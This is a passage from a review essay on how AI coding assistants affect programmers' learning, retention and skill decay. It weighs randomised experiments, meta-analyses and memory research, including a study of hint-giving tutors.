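Whether people learn the new technique depends on what they do with it. A reader who wonders what happens without `.split()` might predict an error, try it, and correct their prediction when they find that `Counter` now counts letters and spaces. Someone who sees only that the function works may not even remember the name `Counter`. Unfamiliar code can also make learning harder. Oertel and colleagues analysed interviews with 33 programmers. Eight of them, mostly less experienced, said AI-written code was harder to understand because it differed from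 what they expected, for instance by using functions they didn't know.

Programmers would remember as much from reviewing code as from writing it only if they did most of the recall and reasoning that writing requires. They would need to know enough to question the code, and they would need to find out when their own reasoning was wrong. An experienced programmer checking payment code might do all this, but a beginner whose homework exercise already passes its tests has little reason to.

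They would also have to use some of the time they saved to understand the code. Oertel's participants took about 25 minutes to write a program themselves and 15 minutes with the chatbot. Ten minutes is long enough to predict the output for several inputs and explain every line. Some participants said they spend extra time understanding AI-written code, but ten admitted that they had checked it only superficially in the experiment, including one who left the rest for later once the tests passed.

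The time saved would help with design only if the programmer did the designing. If they also ask the AI model which data structure to use and accept its answer, they have generated neither the plan nor the code.

Finally, the later test would have to resemble what the programmers had practised. A month of looking for faults in AI-written functions prepares them better to find another fault than to write `count_words` in an empty file.

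## Experiments comparing programmers who learned with and without AI

Researchers can test whether people learn less from code that an AI model writes for them by randomly choosing which programmers practise with AI, then comparing how well both groups do without it. The main experiments of this kind have had mixed results. Professional developers and university students learned less when they had AI, but children learning Python did about as well with it as without it.

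### Learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin asked their 52 developers to learn Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. A program that needs data from ten websites could use it to contact all ten and deal with each reply as it arrives. More than half of the developers had been programming for at least seven years, but none had used Trio.

The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They wrote a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and code that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half could also use a GPT-4o chat assistant, which had access to their code and could write correct solutions to both tasks. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as they could, then gave them a 14-question quiz to take without AI.

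Developers without AI scored an average of 67% and those with it 50%, according to Anthropic. The paper also reports a gap of 17%, but the difference it gives in points, 4.15 out of 27, is about 15%. The effect size, d = 0.74, is almost the same as in Bergh and Vassar's experiment and just as imprecise.

The two groups took about equally long, with no significant difference in speed, so extra time is unlikely to explain why the group without AI did better on the quiz. That group did better even though four of its 26 developers ran out of time on the second task and hadn't completed the work the quiz covered. All 26 AI users finished both tasks. They spent less time coding and more time writing requests and reading the replies.

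The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, but the result fits what happened during the tasks. Both groups read plenty of code, whereas developers with AI typically ran into one error and those without it typically ran into three. Ten of the 12 people who finished both tasks without any errors had AI.

Some of the errors were typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding Trio. One of the functions in the first task had to wait 2.1 seconds and then print a greeting. A developer might write it like this:

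```python
async def delayed_hello():
    trio.sleep(2.1)
    print("Hello World!")
```

If a developer writes `trio.sleep(2.1)` without `await` before it, the greeting appears immediately and Python warns that `sleep` "was never awaited". The developer then has to find out that the program only waits if `await` is there. An AI assistant would normally include it, and someone who pastes the assistant's code might never wonder what the word does, though the quiz covered it.

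Fixing such errors plausibly taught the developers something, just as people learn from correcting their own mistakes elsewhere. But Shen and Tamkin controlled only who had AI, not which errors each developer encountered. The developers without AI also wrote more of the code themselves, which could have produced the same gap.

In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Experiments without such checks may underestimate the effect of AI because some programmers in the "no AI" group used it.

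In a pilot with 20 people on the new platform, the gap on the quiz was much larger (d = 1.7). Small pilots often overestimate effects, and the developers without AI also kept getting stuck on ordinary Python syntax. For the main experiment, the researchers added hints about that syntax so people could spend their time on Trio.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Many of the developers with AI didn't use it to write their code. Shen and Tamkin had screen recordings for 25 of them. Only 16 of the 25 ever asked for code, while 21 asked for an explanation at least once. From the recordings, the researchers sorted 24 developers into six patterns:

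| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
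| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%. The 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, slightly more than the developers who had no AI. If the way people used the assistant caused this difference, AI did no harm to half of the developers who used it.

It's far from certain that the way developers used the assistant caused the differences in their scores, because they chose how to use it. Someone who asks about concepts may be more curious, or may already know enough about this kind of programming to ask a good question. Chance also plays a part. The 86% score comes from only two people, and dividing 24 people into six groups and ranking the groups by score will produce some high ones and some low ones.

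Comparisons between students who used AI and those who didn't can easily mislead if the groups already differed. *It's Complicated* (Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues, 2026) analysed a system that offered students AI-written hints on their programs in a web development course. Students who had received hints in one part of the course were less likely to solve that part's final-project exercises. But the two groups were different from the start, because the system gave hints only after wrong answers and, for most of the period, only to students who had opted in. Students who later received hints differed from those who never did, even on project steps they had begun before their first hint.

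The patterns still suggest what to test next. People who kept asking the assistant to fix their code and people who asked it only about concepts both ran into errors, but the second group fixed theirs alone and scored far higher. If an experiment that assigns people to one approach or the other finds the same difference, it would mean that people have to work out the fixes themselves to learn from their errors.

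In the recordings, nine developers pasted the assistant's code into their files and nine typed it out by hand. Those who typed were slower, working at about the same pace as the developers without AI, but the two groups' quiz scores did not differ notably. This agrees with the disappointing trial of copy-typing in Helsinki, but it is weak evidence. The developers again chose for themselves whether to paste or type, and with nine people in each group, even a difference as large as the one between the main groups could easily have been missed.

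Another four developers mostly wrote their own code and asked the assistant only to clarify things. They worked fairly quickly and did well on the quiz, but they may have been better programmers to begin with.

### Students writing C with ChatGPT

Bergh and Vassar studied less experienced people, mainly first-year computer science students. Each of the three exercises gave them a short C program with one unfinished function. They had up to 30 minutes in total. One group could use ChatGPT, and the other could use Google with its AI features switched off.

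The students who used ChatGPT wrote better code than the web search group (89% against 69%) but recalled less, both immediately afterwards (41% against 53%) and two days later (39% against 52%). They took about 16 minutes, compared with 24, and called 45% of the submitted code their own, compared with 81%.

The first exercise took both groups about four minutes. On the third and hardest exercise, the students with web search spent 11.4 minutes and those with ChatGPT spent 5.9 minutes. Three of the ChatGPT users finished it in under a minute. Both groups rated the later exercises as harder than the first, but mental effort rose less among the ChatGPT users.

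The extra time could explain some of the gap in recall, but the researchers chose not to correct for it statistically because the time was itself a result of having ChatGPT. Comparing students who took equally long would have meant comparing different kinds of student, since 24 minutes was typical without ChatGPT, but a student who took that long with it was probably struggling.

An experiment testing whether people remember better what they produce needs to give everyone equal time. It could have everyone stay for 24 minutes and ask those who finish early to study their code until the time is up. Equal time isn't needed to help a teacher decide whether to allow ChatGPT for homework, because finishing early is part of what happens when students have it.

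Another problem is that the recall score combines questions about general programming concepts with questions about details of the student's own submission, such as how it handled unusual inputs. A student who understands C well could lose points for not remembering a program they had hardly read. Forgetting the program matters if they have to maintain it, but hardly matters for a homework exercise.

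Bergh and Vassar's ChatGPT users also worked in very different ways. Fifteen of the 29 pasted in the instructions or the starting code and accepted the answer. The other 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. The researchers hadn't planned to compare the two, but the split makes the ChatGPT group's 41% average hard to interpret. If the 14 who wrote their own code remembered as much as the web search group, 53%, the 15 who pasted must have averaged about 30%. The effect of pasting could therefore be much larger than the 12-point difference between the ChatGPT and web search groups.

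One student tried to use ChatGPT as a tutor, asking it for questions and hints instead of solutions. The conversation kept returning to the same points without making progress, and the student ran out of time during the second exercise.

### Children learning Python with Codex

The early result that points the other way comes from *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, by Kazemitabaar and colleagues. Their 69 learners were aged 10 to 17 (average about 12 and a half) and had never programmed in a text-based language. The learners first had an introduction using Scratch, in which children build programs out of blocks. The researchers then paired learners with similar test scores and randomly gave one of each pair access to Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI.

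The training consisted of 45 two-part tasks over seven 90-minute sessions. In each task, the children first wrote a program, with or without Codex, and then all of them modified a working program without Codex. Instructors checked each answer and sent back wrong ones with comments. Children who had been stuck for long enough could skip a task, and then saw the correct solution before modifying it.

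During training, the children with Codex scored 80% on writing programs, compared with 44% for those without it, and took about 60% as long. When they used Codex for a task, they submitted its code unchanged about half the time, and a third of all their requests were exact copies of the task description. But they did no worse than the others when they had to modify the code by hand.

Everyone took a test without Codex the day after training ended, and another with new tasks a week later:

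| Average score | Next day, trained with Codex | Next day, trained without | A week later, trained with Codex | A week later, trained without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 61% | 63% | 59% | 50% |
| Modifying code | 60% | 59% | 48% | 35% |
| Multiple choice | 49% | 42% | 44% | 35% |

None of these overall differences was statistically significant. The Codex group also had more practice, because it got through more of the course. On the last topic, arrays, 23 of the 33 children with Codex finished all the tasks, compared with 9 of the 36 without it. The researchers didn't count a child's scores on any topic that the child had got less than halfway through. If anything, this should have favoured the group without Codex, since its slower members weren't marked on the hardest topics.

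One result went against Codex. When writing code a week later, the children who had trained with it made an average of 1.6 errors per task, and the others made 1.0. This may only be because the Codex group kept trying. They skipped 14% of the tasks on that test, while the other group skipped 33%, and a child who skips a task doesn't make errors in it. The difference would also be expected if children learn from the errors they run into and those using Codex ran into fewer during training.

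Codex seems to have helped the children who already knew the most. Among children with higher scores on the Scratch test, the Codex group scored 86% for writing code a week later, compared with 63% for the group without it. Among children with lower scores, the Codex group scored 34% and the other group 36%. Each of these groups had only 16 to 18 children, and the researchers made many comparisons, so some of the difference could be luck. Still, the result is the opposite of what one would expect if relying on AI generally made children learn less.

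Of the 90 children who started, 21 dropped out. If children who found the course hard were more likely to leave one group than the other, the groups would no longer be comparable. The children who remained in the two groups had similar scores on the Scratch test (63% and 60%), which makes this less of a worry.

### Learning less or forgetting faster

In both Shen and Tamkin's experiment and Bergh and Vassar's, the AI users had learned less by the time they finished. Shen and Tamkin tested everyone only once, so their experiment can't show whether the AI users also forgot faster.

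Bergh and Vassar found no significant difference in forgetting, but both groups lost only one or two points in 48 hours, so the experiment had almost no chance of showing that one group forgot faster.

Taking the first quiz may have reduced forgetting in both groups. Researchers could avoid this by testing half of each group immediately and the other half only after the delay.

The children's experiment covered a longer period, and the group without AI seems to have lost more. Over the week, its score for writing code fell by 13 points, while the Codex group's fell by 2. Its score for modifying code fell by about 24 points, compared with 12 for the Codex group. The researchers didn't test whether these differences were significant, and the children without Codex skipped many tasks in the second test. They may have been discouraged rather than forgetful, especially as the Codex group was keener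 to continue programming after the study. The experiment therefore isn't good evidence that AI slows forgetting, but it doesn't support the idea that AI speeds it up either.

Forgetting is also hard to compare between people who start at different levels. Suppose one learner's score on a `count_words` quiz falls from 60% to 40%, while another's falls from 30% to 20%. The first has lost twice as many points, but both have lost a third of their original score, so which of them forgot faster depends on the measure of forgetting used. The same problem affects the question in which Bergh and Vassar's students had to write out a line of their own code. The web search group lost more, but far fewer of the ChatGPT users had been able to write the line in the first place.

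A cleaner test would have the AI users keep studying until they scored as well as the others, then test both groups again a month later. If the groups still scored equally well, AI would only have slowed the initial learning, and extra practice at the start could make up for it. If the AI users scored lower, something about how they learned would have left them with weaker memories despite their equal scores before the delay. The theory of storage strength allows for this, but none of these experiments could have detected it.

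### Coding agents and longer delays

A coding agent leaves the programmer even less to do than the chat assistants in these experiments. Balepur and colleagues tested an agent in their web game experiment, where the comparison group had only the chatbot, which gave short snippets of code.

The students with the agent scored much lower on questions about their own code (d above 0.8). They were worse at naming its functions, recognising pieces of it, and saying what a piece was for. But they were about as good as the other students at predicting how the website would change if someone altered a line. Perhaps that question was too easy, or people can learn how a program behaves by trying it out while an agent does the coding.

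Among students with the chatbot, those who had done better on an earlier web programming test built better games. Nearly all the students with the agent built games that scored highly, so a teacher who marked only the games couldn't have told the stronger students from the weaker ones. But how well the students with the agent understood the code still depended on how much they had known beforehand.

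When the students extended their games without the agent, those who had written their own code did better only after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each game's first version. This adjustment has the same problem as adjusting for time. Most agent users had good games, so one with a mediocre game was probably weaker than average, while a chatbot user with an equally mediocre game might have been typical. Comparing the two could make the agent look harmful even if it weren't. The researchers also adjusted for the earlier test, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The agent users' lower scores on the questions about the code don't depend on any such adjustment.

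*AI Cosmos (2026)* compared three ways of using AI, with no group working without it. Of the 54 participants, 17 had an ordinary chat assistant, 18 had an AI model acting as a teacher, and 19 had a workbench in which they wrote, ran and debugged code with the model's help. All three groups then solved new problems. The workbench group improved the most, both among people who had known little beforehand and those who had known more. This fits the idea that people need to do the coding themselves, but the workbench also came with a specially designed scenario, which may have helped.

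*Clearing the Fog of War* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another randomised experiment, by Gardella and colleagues, in which some people programmed with the AI tool Copilot and others with a human partner. The Copilot users did better on the task, but there was no significant difference when everyone took a test alone a week later. This is weak evidence about how using Copilot compares with working unaided, because a human partner can also do the thinking for you. Mihaylova and colleagues mention a further randomised experiment, in which 33 students had either an AI tutor that knew what they were working on, a general chatbot or no AI. It found no significant differences in learning, but with about 11 students in each group it could have detected only a very large difference.

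Long delays between learning and testing are rarer still. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice (2026)* describes a trial in an introductory computer science course where students took a final test on paper about six weeks after the lesson being evaluated. They took it in a supervised exam room, so they couldn't use AI. This tests retention much better than a quiz on the same afternoon. But the trial compared four ways of teaching students to write prompts, and had no group that learned without AI. According to a review that Mihaylova and colleagues cite, most studies of AI that adapts to individual computer science students have lasted a single semester, which leaves open how long the students retain what they learn.

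### What happens when studies are pooled

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies, with 1,069 participants, that compared the exam scores of people who learned to program with and without AI. The search covered studies published up to early December 2025, so the meta-analysis doesn't include the later experiments by Shen and Tamkin, Bergh and Vassar, and Balepur.

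The average effect was g = 0.14 in favour of AI, but the true effect could easily be zero (plausible range −0.18 to 0.47). This average combines two kinds of exam. In three studies, students who had learned with AI could also use it in the exam, and their advantage was large (g = 0.76). In the other seven, nobody had AI in the exam, and the effect was −0.06 (plausible range −0.36 to 0.24).

Only the exams taken without AI measure learning. They provide no evidence that learning with AI makes students better or worse at programming without it, but they don't rule out a moderate loss of skill.

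The two newer experiments found losses of about 0.7, far from the average of −0.06, but they are small enough that a true loss of 0.2 or 0.3 would be compatible with all three results. The individual studies behind the average also varied a great deal, so AI could have helped in some courses and done harm in others.

Courses may show smaller effects because students also have lectures, exercises and time to revise, which can make up for what they missed while using AI. Maier and colleagues also note that many of the studies didn't control whether students used AI as intended. If 25% of paid participants ignored an explicit ban during a single session, some students probably did the same over several weeks of homework, which would bring the two groups' exam scores closer together. Six of the ten studies didn't assign students at random, so their groups may have differed from the start.

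### Why the results disagree

The children's training is the most convincing explanation for their results. Each time Codex wrote a program for them, their next task was to modify a program by hand. This is close to studying a worked example and then solving a similar problem, which suits beginners. Shen and Tamkin's developers and Bergh and Vassar's students had no such task between finishing their code and taking the quiz.

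The experiments also differed in what AI replaced. The children without Codex scored 44% when writing programs, so much of the work Codex did for the others would have been unsuccessful. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 22 of the 26 developers without AI finished both tasks, and in Bergh and Vassar's, the students without ChatGPT scored 69%. These people could mostly do the work themselves, so they could lose more learning by giving it to AI. Research on retrieval and desirable difficulties would predict this, since effort helps most when it succeeds.

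But that doesn't fully explain why only the stronger children seemed to benefit from Codex. The weakest children failed most often without it, so they should have benefited most. Perhaps they couldn't follow the code that Codex gave them, while the stronger ones already understood loops and conditions from Scratch and only had to learn how to write them in Python. If so, AI-written code teaches most when a learner can understand it but couldn't yet have written it, though this is a guess based on a few dozen children.

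Age itself may matter, but these experiments can't isolate its effect because the children and adults also differed in what they knew, how they trained, how long they trained and which tests they took. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that even experienced developers learn less with AI when the material is new. The developers without AI scored higher at every level of experience, although only four people had fewer than four years of experience.

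The studies also used different tests. Bergh and Vassar and Balepur asked people about their own programs, which puts anyone who never read the code at a disadvantage. The children had to solve new tasks, where that disadvantage disappeared. The difference in tests can't explain all the results, because Shen and Tamkin's quiz covered Trio in general and the AI users still did worse.

How people used the time they saved may be just as important. The children all attended the same number of sessions, so those with Codex used the extra time to do more tasks. Bergh and Vassar's students could leave when they had finished, and the ChatGPT users left early instead of doing more exercises.

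All of these experiments used much weaker models than programmers have now, and most used a chat window. Some of Shen and Tamkin's developers spent several minutes composing a single request, rereading the instructions and rewriting their question, and probably learned something from it. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because people who use them have less need to think about what to ask. Balepur's results also suggest this, but the experiment had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show how much learning agent users lose by comparison.

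## How long programming skill lasts when it is not used

The experiments with AI tested people who were learning something new. Programmers who mastered loops and dictionaries years ago worry instead about whether they will still be able to write a function like `count_words` after a year of having an AI model write all such functions for them.

Psychologists call this loss skill decay and have studied it for more than a century. Tatel (2023) describes in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* how some of the first researchers experimented on themselves. Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, then practised for another 11 days. Hill tested himself on a typewriter after 25 years without practice, and again after 50 years, when he was over 80. People in these early studies usually did worse when they resumed than when they had stopped,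 but relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it, as Bjork and Bjork's theory of storage strength would predict.

### How fast unused skills fade

The best-known figures come from a 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues, which combined 189 results from 53 articles. According to Tatel, people who had gone less than a day without practice had lost almost nothing (0.01 standard deviations), while those who had gone a year or more had lost 1.40 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the larger loss means that the average person did worse after the break than about 92% of people had done at the end of training.

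That last figure is uncertain, because only about 2% of the results, or roughly four of them, came from breaks of more than a year. About half came from breaks of a week or less. Wang's dissertation, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found an average loss of 0.38 across 111 results. People lost very little within a day and between 0.24 and 0.84 over longer breaks of up to six months, but the loss didn't grow steadily with time.

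Skill loss also depends on the type of task, but Arthur's and Wang's reviews don't give a clear forecast for programming. In Arthur's review, people lost more on mental tasks (1.15) than on physical ones (0.75), and more accuracy (1.02) than speed (0.33). These results suggest larger losses for programming, which is almost entirely mental and where a quick wrong answer is little use. But Wang found smaller losses on tasks with many steps than on tasks with few (0.26 against 0.50), and on tasks whose conditions keep changing than on stable ones (0.20 against 0.61). Programming usually has many steps and changing conditions, so Wang's results suggest smaller losses.

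Tatel's dissertation led to a much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), with 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. On average, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without regular practice, or about one standard deviation over a year. People had lost half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months on tests of accuracy and about 13 months on tests of speed.

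The review covered only skills that involve movement, such as medical procedures and sports, so it doesn't show that programmers forget half of what they know in 6.5 months. Tatel left out tests in which people only describe a procedure or choose the right answer. Typing `count_words` involves movement, but a programmer who can no longer write it has probably forgotten how to build up the counts rather than how to type.

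How well people first learned a skill should also affect how long it lasts. Overlearning means continuing to practise a task after one can already do it. A 1992 review by Driskell and colleagues found that it improved retention by 0.63 standard deviations. Arthur and colleagues found little sign of a benefit, but 87% of the studies in their review didn't report enough about the original training to tell.

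If overlearning does help, figures from people who have just finished a training course may overstate how much someone who has written code for ten years would forget, and may be more relevant to a beginner. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in it. A learner who can only just write `count_words` today could become unable to write it after forgetting only a little, even if they forget no faster than anyone else. So if two people learn a task unequally well, later only one of them may still be able to do it.

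But few programmers stop writing code completely. Someone who leaves most of the code to an AI model may still change a line by hand now and then, and the 2025 review lists occasional use as something that may slow the loss of skill.

### How programmers forget their own code

Research on forgetting among programmers has mostly asked how well they remember a particular program, which isn't the same as remembering how to program.

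In 2018 Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues, in *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, asked 60 open-source developers to pick a file they had worked on and rate how well they still knew it, without looking. The researchers compared the ratings with the project's records of who had changed the file and when. They used a simple formula for forgetting:

R = e^(−t/s)

Here R is the share of familiarity that remains, t is the number of days since the developer last edited the file, and s is the strength of the memory. A larger s means slower forgetting. Among the 27 developers who had edited their file on only one day, the typical value of s was 65. With s at 65, the formula predicts that half of the familiarity remains after 45 days and a quarter after 90.

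Developers who had edited a file on more days knew it better (a correlation of 0.67), as did those who had written more of its current lines (0.55). But those who said they kept track of other people's changes to the file knew it no better than those who didn't (0.04). If the same holds for changes made by an AI model, tracking them may do little to preserve a programmer's knowledge of the file. However, the researchers didn't ask what "keeping track" involved, and it could mean anything from studying each change to glancing at a notification.

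All these figures depend on developers judging their own memory. The researchers asked each developer only once, so they inferred the forgetting curve by comparing people who had gone different lengths of time since their last edit.

In *What Developers (Care to) Recall*, Krüger and Hebig interviewed 17 experienced developers, mostly about small systems they had worked on, and checked their answers against the code. The developers got 80% of the answers right. They were good at recalling what a file was for and which data it changed. They did worse on the details of single methods, such as what inputs a method needs, with average scores of 55% to 75%. Fewer than half could say how big a file was or when someone had last changed it.

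The developers' scores did not clearly depend on how long ago they had edited the code. They tended to remember the kinds of information they considered important, and few thought method details were worth remembering, since anyone can look them up in the code. But they rated importance after trying to answer the questions, so some may have rated information as less important because they had just failed to recall it.

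Programmers can also benefit from earlier work even when they remember few of its details. In *Field Experiment of the Memory Retention of Programmers Regarding Source Code* (Fekete and Porkoláb, 2023), master's students had to find one line in a small C++ program and replace it with code the researchers supplied. Two months later, 16 of them did the same task again. On a list of names that might have appeared in the program, they ticked 43% of the real ones and 22% of the false ones. Yet the 12 students whose times were recorded in both sessions took about 25 minutes the first time and 10 minutes the second.

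Eight of those 12 could describe steps of their earlier solution, and they needed about 5 minutes the second time, compared with about 20 for the other four. These eight had also been faster the first time (19 minutes against 37), so they may have been better programmers. Some of the improvement could also have come from the advanced C++ course the students were taking. There was no comparison group that saw the program for the first time at the later session.

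*Investigating the Impact of Forgetting in Software Development* (Ünal, Tüzün and colleagues, 2022) is a registered plan for a controlled experiment in which 40 final-year students would work on a Java project. Half would do a first and a last task eight days apart, and the other half would also do two tasks in between. No results from the full experiment seem to have been published. In a pilot with four people, the two who did the extra tasks finished the last task in 73 and 99 minutes, while the other two took 175 and 229. But the two who did the extra tasks had already been faster on the first task. Even with 40 students, the design couldn't have separated forgetting from practice, because the extra tasks gave students more experience with the code as well as a shorter break from it.

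None of these studies tested whether programmers who stop writing code get worse at writing new programs. An older study by Kang and Hahn, which Krüger and Hebig mention, comes a little closer. It found that developers' knowledge of methods faded more easily than their knowledge of particular technologies or of the field their software was for.

### Whether experienced programmers are losing skill to AI

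Some professionals now write very little code by hand. In October 2026, when Anthropic published its filing to go public, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported that Claude, the company's AI model, now writes 90% of its own code. This suggests that writing code line by line is becoming a skill Anthropic's engineers seldom practise, though their programming work may not have fallen by as much as 90%, since they may still plan, read and correct what Claude writes.

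To find out whether engineers who have stopped writing their own code are getting worse, researchers would have to test them without AI, retest them months later, and compare them with similar engineers who kept writing their own. Nobody seems to have published such a test. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the evidence on deskilling in software consists of companies' data about code and programmers' self-reports.

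In the online discussions analyzed in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), developers described a collective loss of skill. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers over time, but it asked how they thought their work had changed and didn't test what they could do. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which wasn't limited to programmers, participants' confidence in solving difficult problems on their own fell from 90.0% to 72.7% over three rounds of questions. They may have lost ability, or they may have become more modest after comparing themselves with an AI model.

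Surveys could also miss a real decline in skill. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a warning by Joyner and colleagues that people may not notice their own skills fading when they rely on AI. In a randomised trial by Becker and colleagues, described in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026), experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. If programmers can be so wrong about a task they have just finished, their impressions of how their skills have changed over a year are weak evidence.

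Some writers present experiments on learning as evidence that skills decay. *Agents That Teach* (2026) describes skill atrophy as the gradual deterioration of abilities people don't practise, and cites Shen and Tamkin's experiment in support. But the developers in that experiment had never used the Trio library before, so it couldn't show them losing skill with it.

The same confusion can arise with longer studies in other subjects. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues with 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. The students chose whether to use AI and were learning new material throughout, so they may have learned less of it without forgetting anything they already knew. In a four-week study by Rani and colleagues,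 people's accuracy on new questions right after using AI fell from week to week. The study had no group that worked without AI, so the cause of the decline is hard to determine.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review in which several studies found that people did better with AI but had no advantage once they lost access to it. This suggests that they gained no lasting benefit from the AI, but not that their skills decayed. The review also found that people sometimes did worse than everyone else after losing access, which is more worrying.

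The most direct evidence about experienced workers comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who perform colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before their clinics introduced an AI system that helped spot adenomas, the doctors found at least one in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they still did without AI.

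That drop of about a fifth among people who were already skilled is consistent with deskilling, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists several reasons for doubt. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many have adenomas. The study covered only 19 doctors and didn't report how long they spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, although both should have fallen if the doctors had become worse at seeing them. The study is a reason to test programmers in the same way, with a comparison group, but it can't replace that test.

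### Whether unaided skill still matters

Even if programmers lose the ability to work alone, the fourth premise also requires that the loss matters, and there's a serious argument that it doesn't. A person working with AI can often do more than the same person could alone, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* accepts, and most programmers will rarely have to work without it. The developers Krüger and Hebig studied had already decided that many details weren't worth remembering in 2020 or earlier, before AI wrote much of any programmer's code.

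The usual reply is that somebody has to check the AI model's output. *Vibe Coding* (2026) quotes a warning from Anthropic that junior engineers who rely on AI may never develop the skills they need to validate its code. A developer in the online discussions called this a "Catch-22", because using AI well takes experience that engineers used to gain by doing the work themselves.

The two sides mostly discuss different parts of the skill. If someone runs the familiar `count_words` on "The dog saw the other dog.", Python reports no error, but every count comes out as 1, although "the" and "dog" both occur twice. The function splits the text only at spaces, so it treats "dog" and "dog." as different words, and it treats "The" and "the" as different because of the capital letter.

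An AI model can fix this in seconds, so the programmer doesn't need to remember the command that turns capitals into small letters. The argument that unaided skill matters little is convincing for syntax and for writing routine code. But someone has to notice that the counts are wrong, which requires some idea of what they should be. They also have to decide which words to treat as the same. If the text mentions a woman called Rose and a rose in a garden, ignoring capitals would merge the two. To make that decision, they need to understand what the code does, even if they don't write it.

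So the reply covers concepts, tracing and only part of debugging, because AI models can find and repair many faults themselves. People are needed for the faults that models miss or can't fix, which should become rarer as models improve but may also become harder to find. In interviews that Starr and Storey published in 2025, developers said that AI made their work easier at first but harder later, when they had to debug code they hadn't written. Someone who has stopped practising may be ill-prepared to take over at that point.

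It isn't clear whether people can stay good at checking code if they never write any. People who read and test an AI model's code every day practice tracing code and judging whether a design makes sense, so they may keep those skills even as they lose the ability to write code from scratch. But people who trace code well also tend to write it well, and nobody has tested whether one skill can last for years without the other.

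Forgetting a skill also matters more when someone has little time to relearn it. Tatel gives the example of a doctor who learns to put a breathing tube into a patient's windpipe but might need to do it only twice in five years. The doctor can't take a week to practise when the patient arrives. A programmer usually has more time, and an experienced one who has forgotten how to write a counting loop should relearn it quickly, as the typists did. A beginner who has only ever pasted the function in would have to learn it for the first time.

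## Ways of using AI that keep the learner recalling and repairing

Learners can use an AI model and still practice recalling and fixing code. They can try a problem before asking for help, ask for a hint rather than code, and work out what is wrong before asking for a fix. Once they have working code, they can predict its output or explain it before running it, then close it and rewrite it from memory, and return to the problem some days later. Each habit restores some of the recall or correction that reading leaves out, but experiments testing these habits with AI have had mixed results.

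### Hints instead of answers

The best-known test of hints is the trial with about a thousand mathematics students in which a plain GPT-4 tutor raised practice scores but lowered exam scores. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which took place in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam without laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one they had practised. Some classes practised with only their notes and a textbook, and the others had one of two GPT-4 tutors.

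An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the tutors' instructions. The plain tutor had the problem and an instruction to help the student solve it. The hint-giving tutor also had the solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers. Its instructions were to ask students for their work so far before helping, start with as little information as possible, and never give the full solution.

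| Average score | Notes and textbook | Plain tutor | Hint-giving tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems | 28% | 42% | 64% |
| Exam without AI | 32% | 27% | 32% |

The figures for the tutors are adjusted for students' earlier grades and other differences. The 17% loss in the exam is relative to the textbook group's score and amounts to about five points, or a fifth of a standard deviation.

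The hint-giving tutor prevented that loss but didn't improve learning. Its users scored more than twice as high in practice as students with only a textbook but did no better in the exam, although they believed they had. The exam came at the end of the same session, so the trial didn't measure retention.

It's hard to tell how much the hints mattered, because the tutor that gave them also had the right answers. When the researchers repeatedly asked the plain tutor for the answer, it was right only 51% of the time. But they found no clear sign that its faulty reasoning on a practice problem lowered scores on the matching exam problem. Students using the plain tutor mostly asked for the answer, so they were probably copying without taking much in. They could copy just as easily from a current model, though it would make far fewer mistakes.

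*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) reports a smaller experiment with 274 people. Those who got ChatGPT's hints learned more mathematics than those who got no help, and about as much as those who got hints written by human tutors.

Programming students have had less consistent results. Mihaylova and colleagues describe a classroom experiment in which students with AI-written hints did better than a comparison group on tasks where the hints were available. On eight tasks without hints, they solved the tasks faster than the comparison group, but their submissions succeeded less often at first. This gap in success shrank as students resubmitted.

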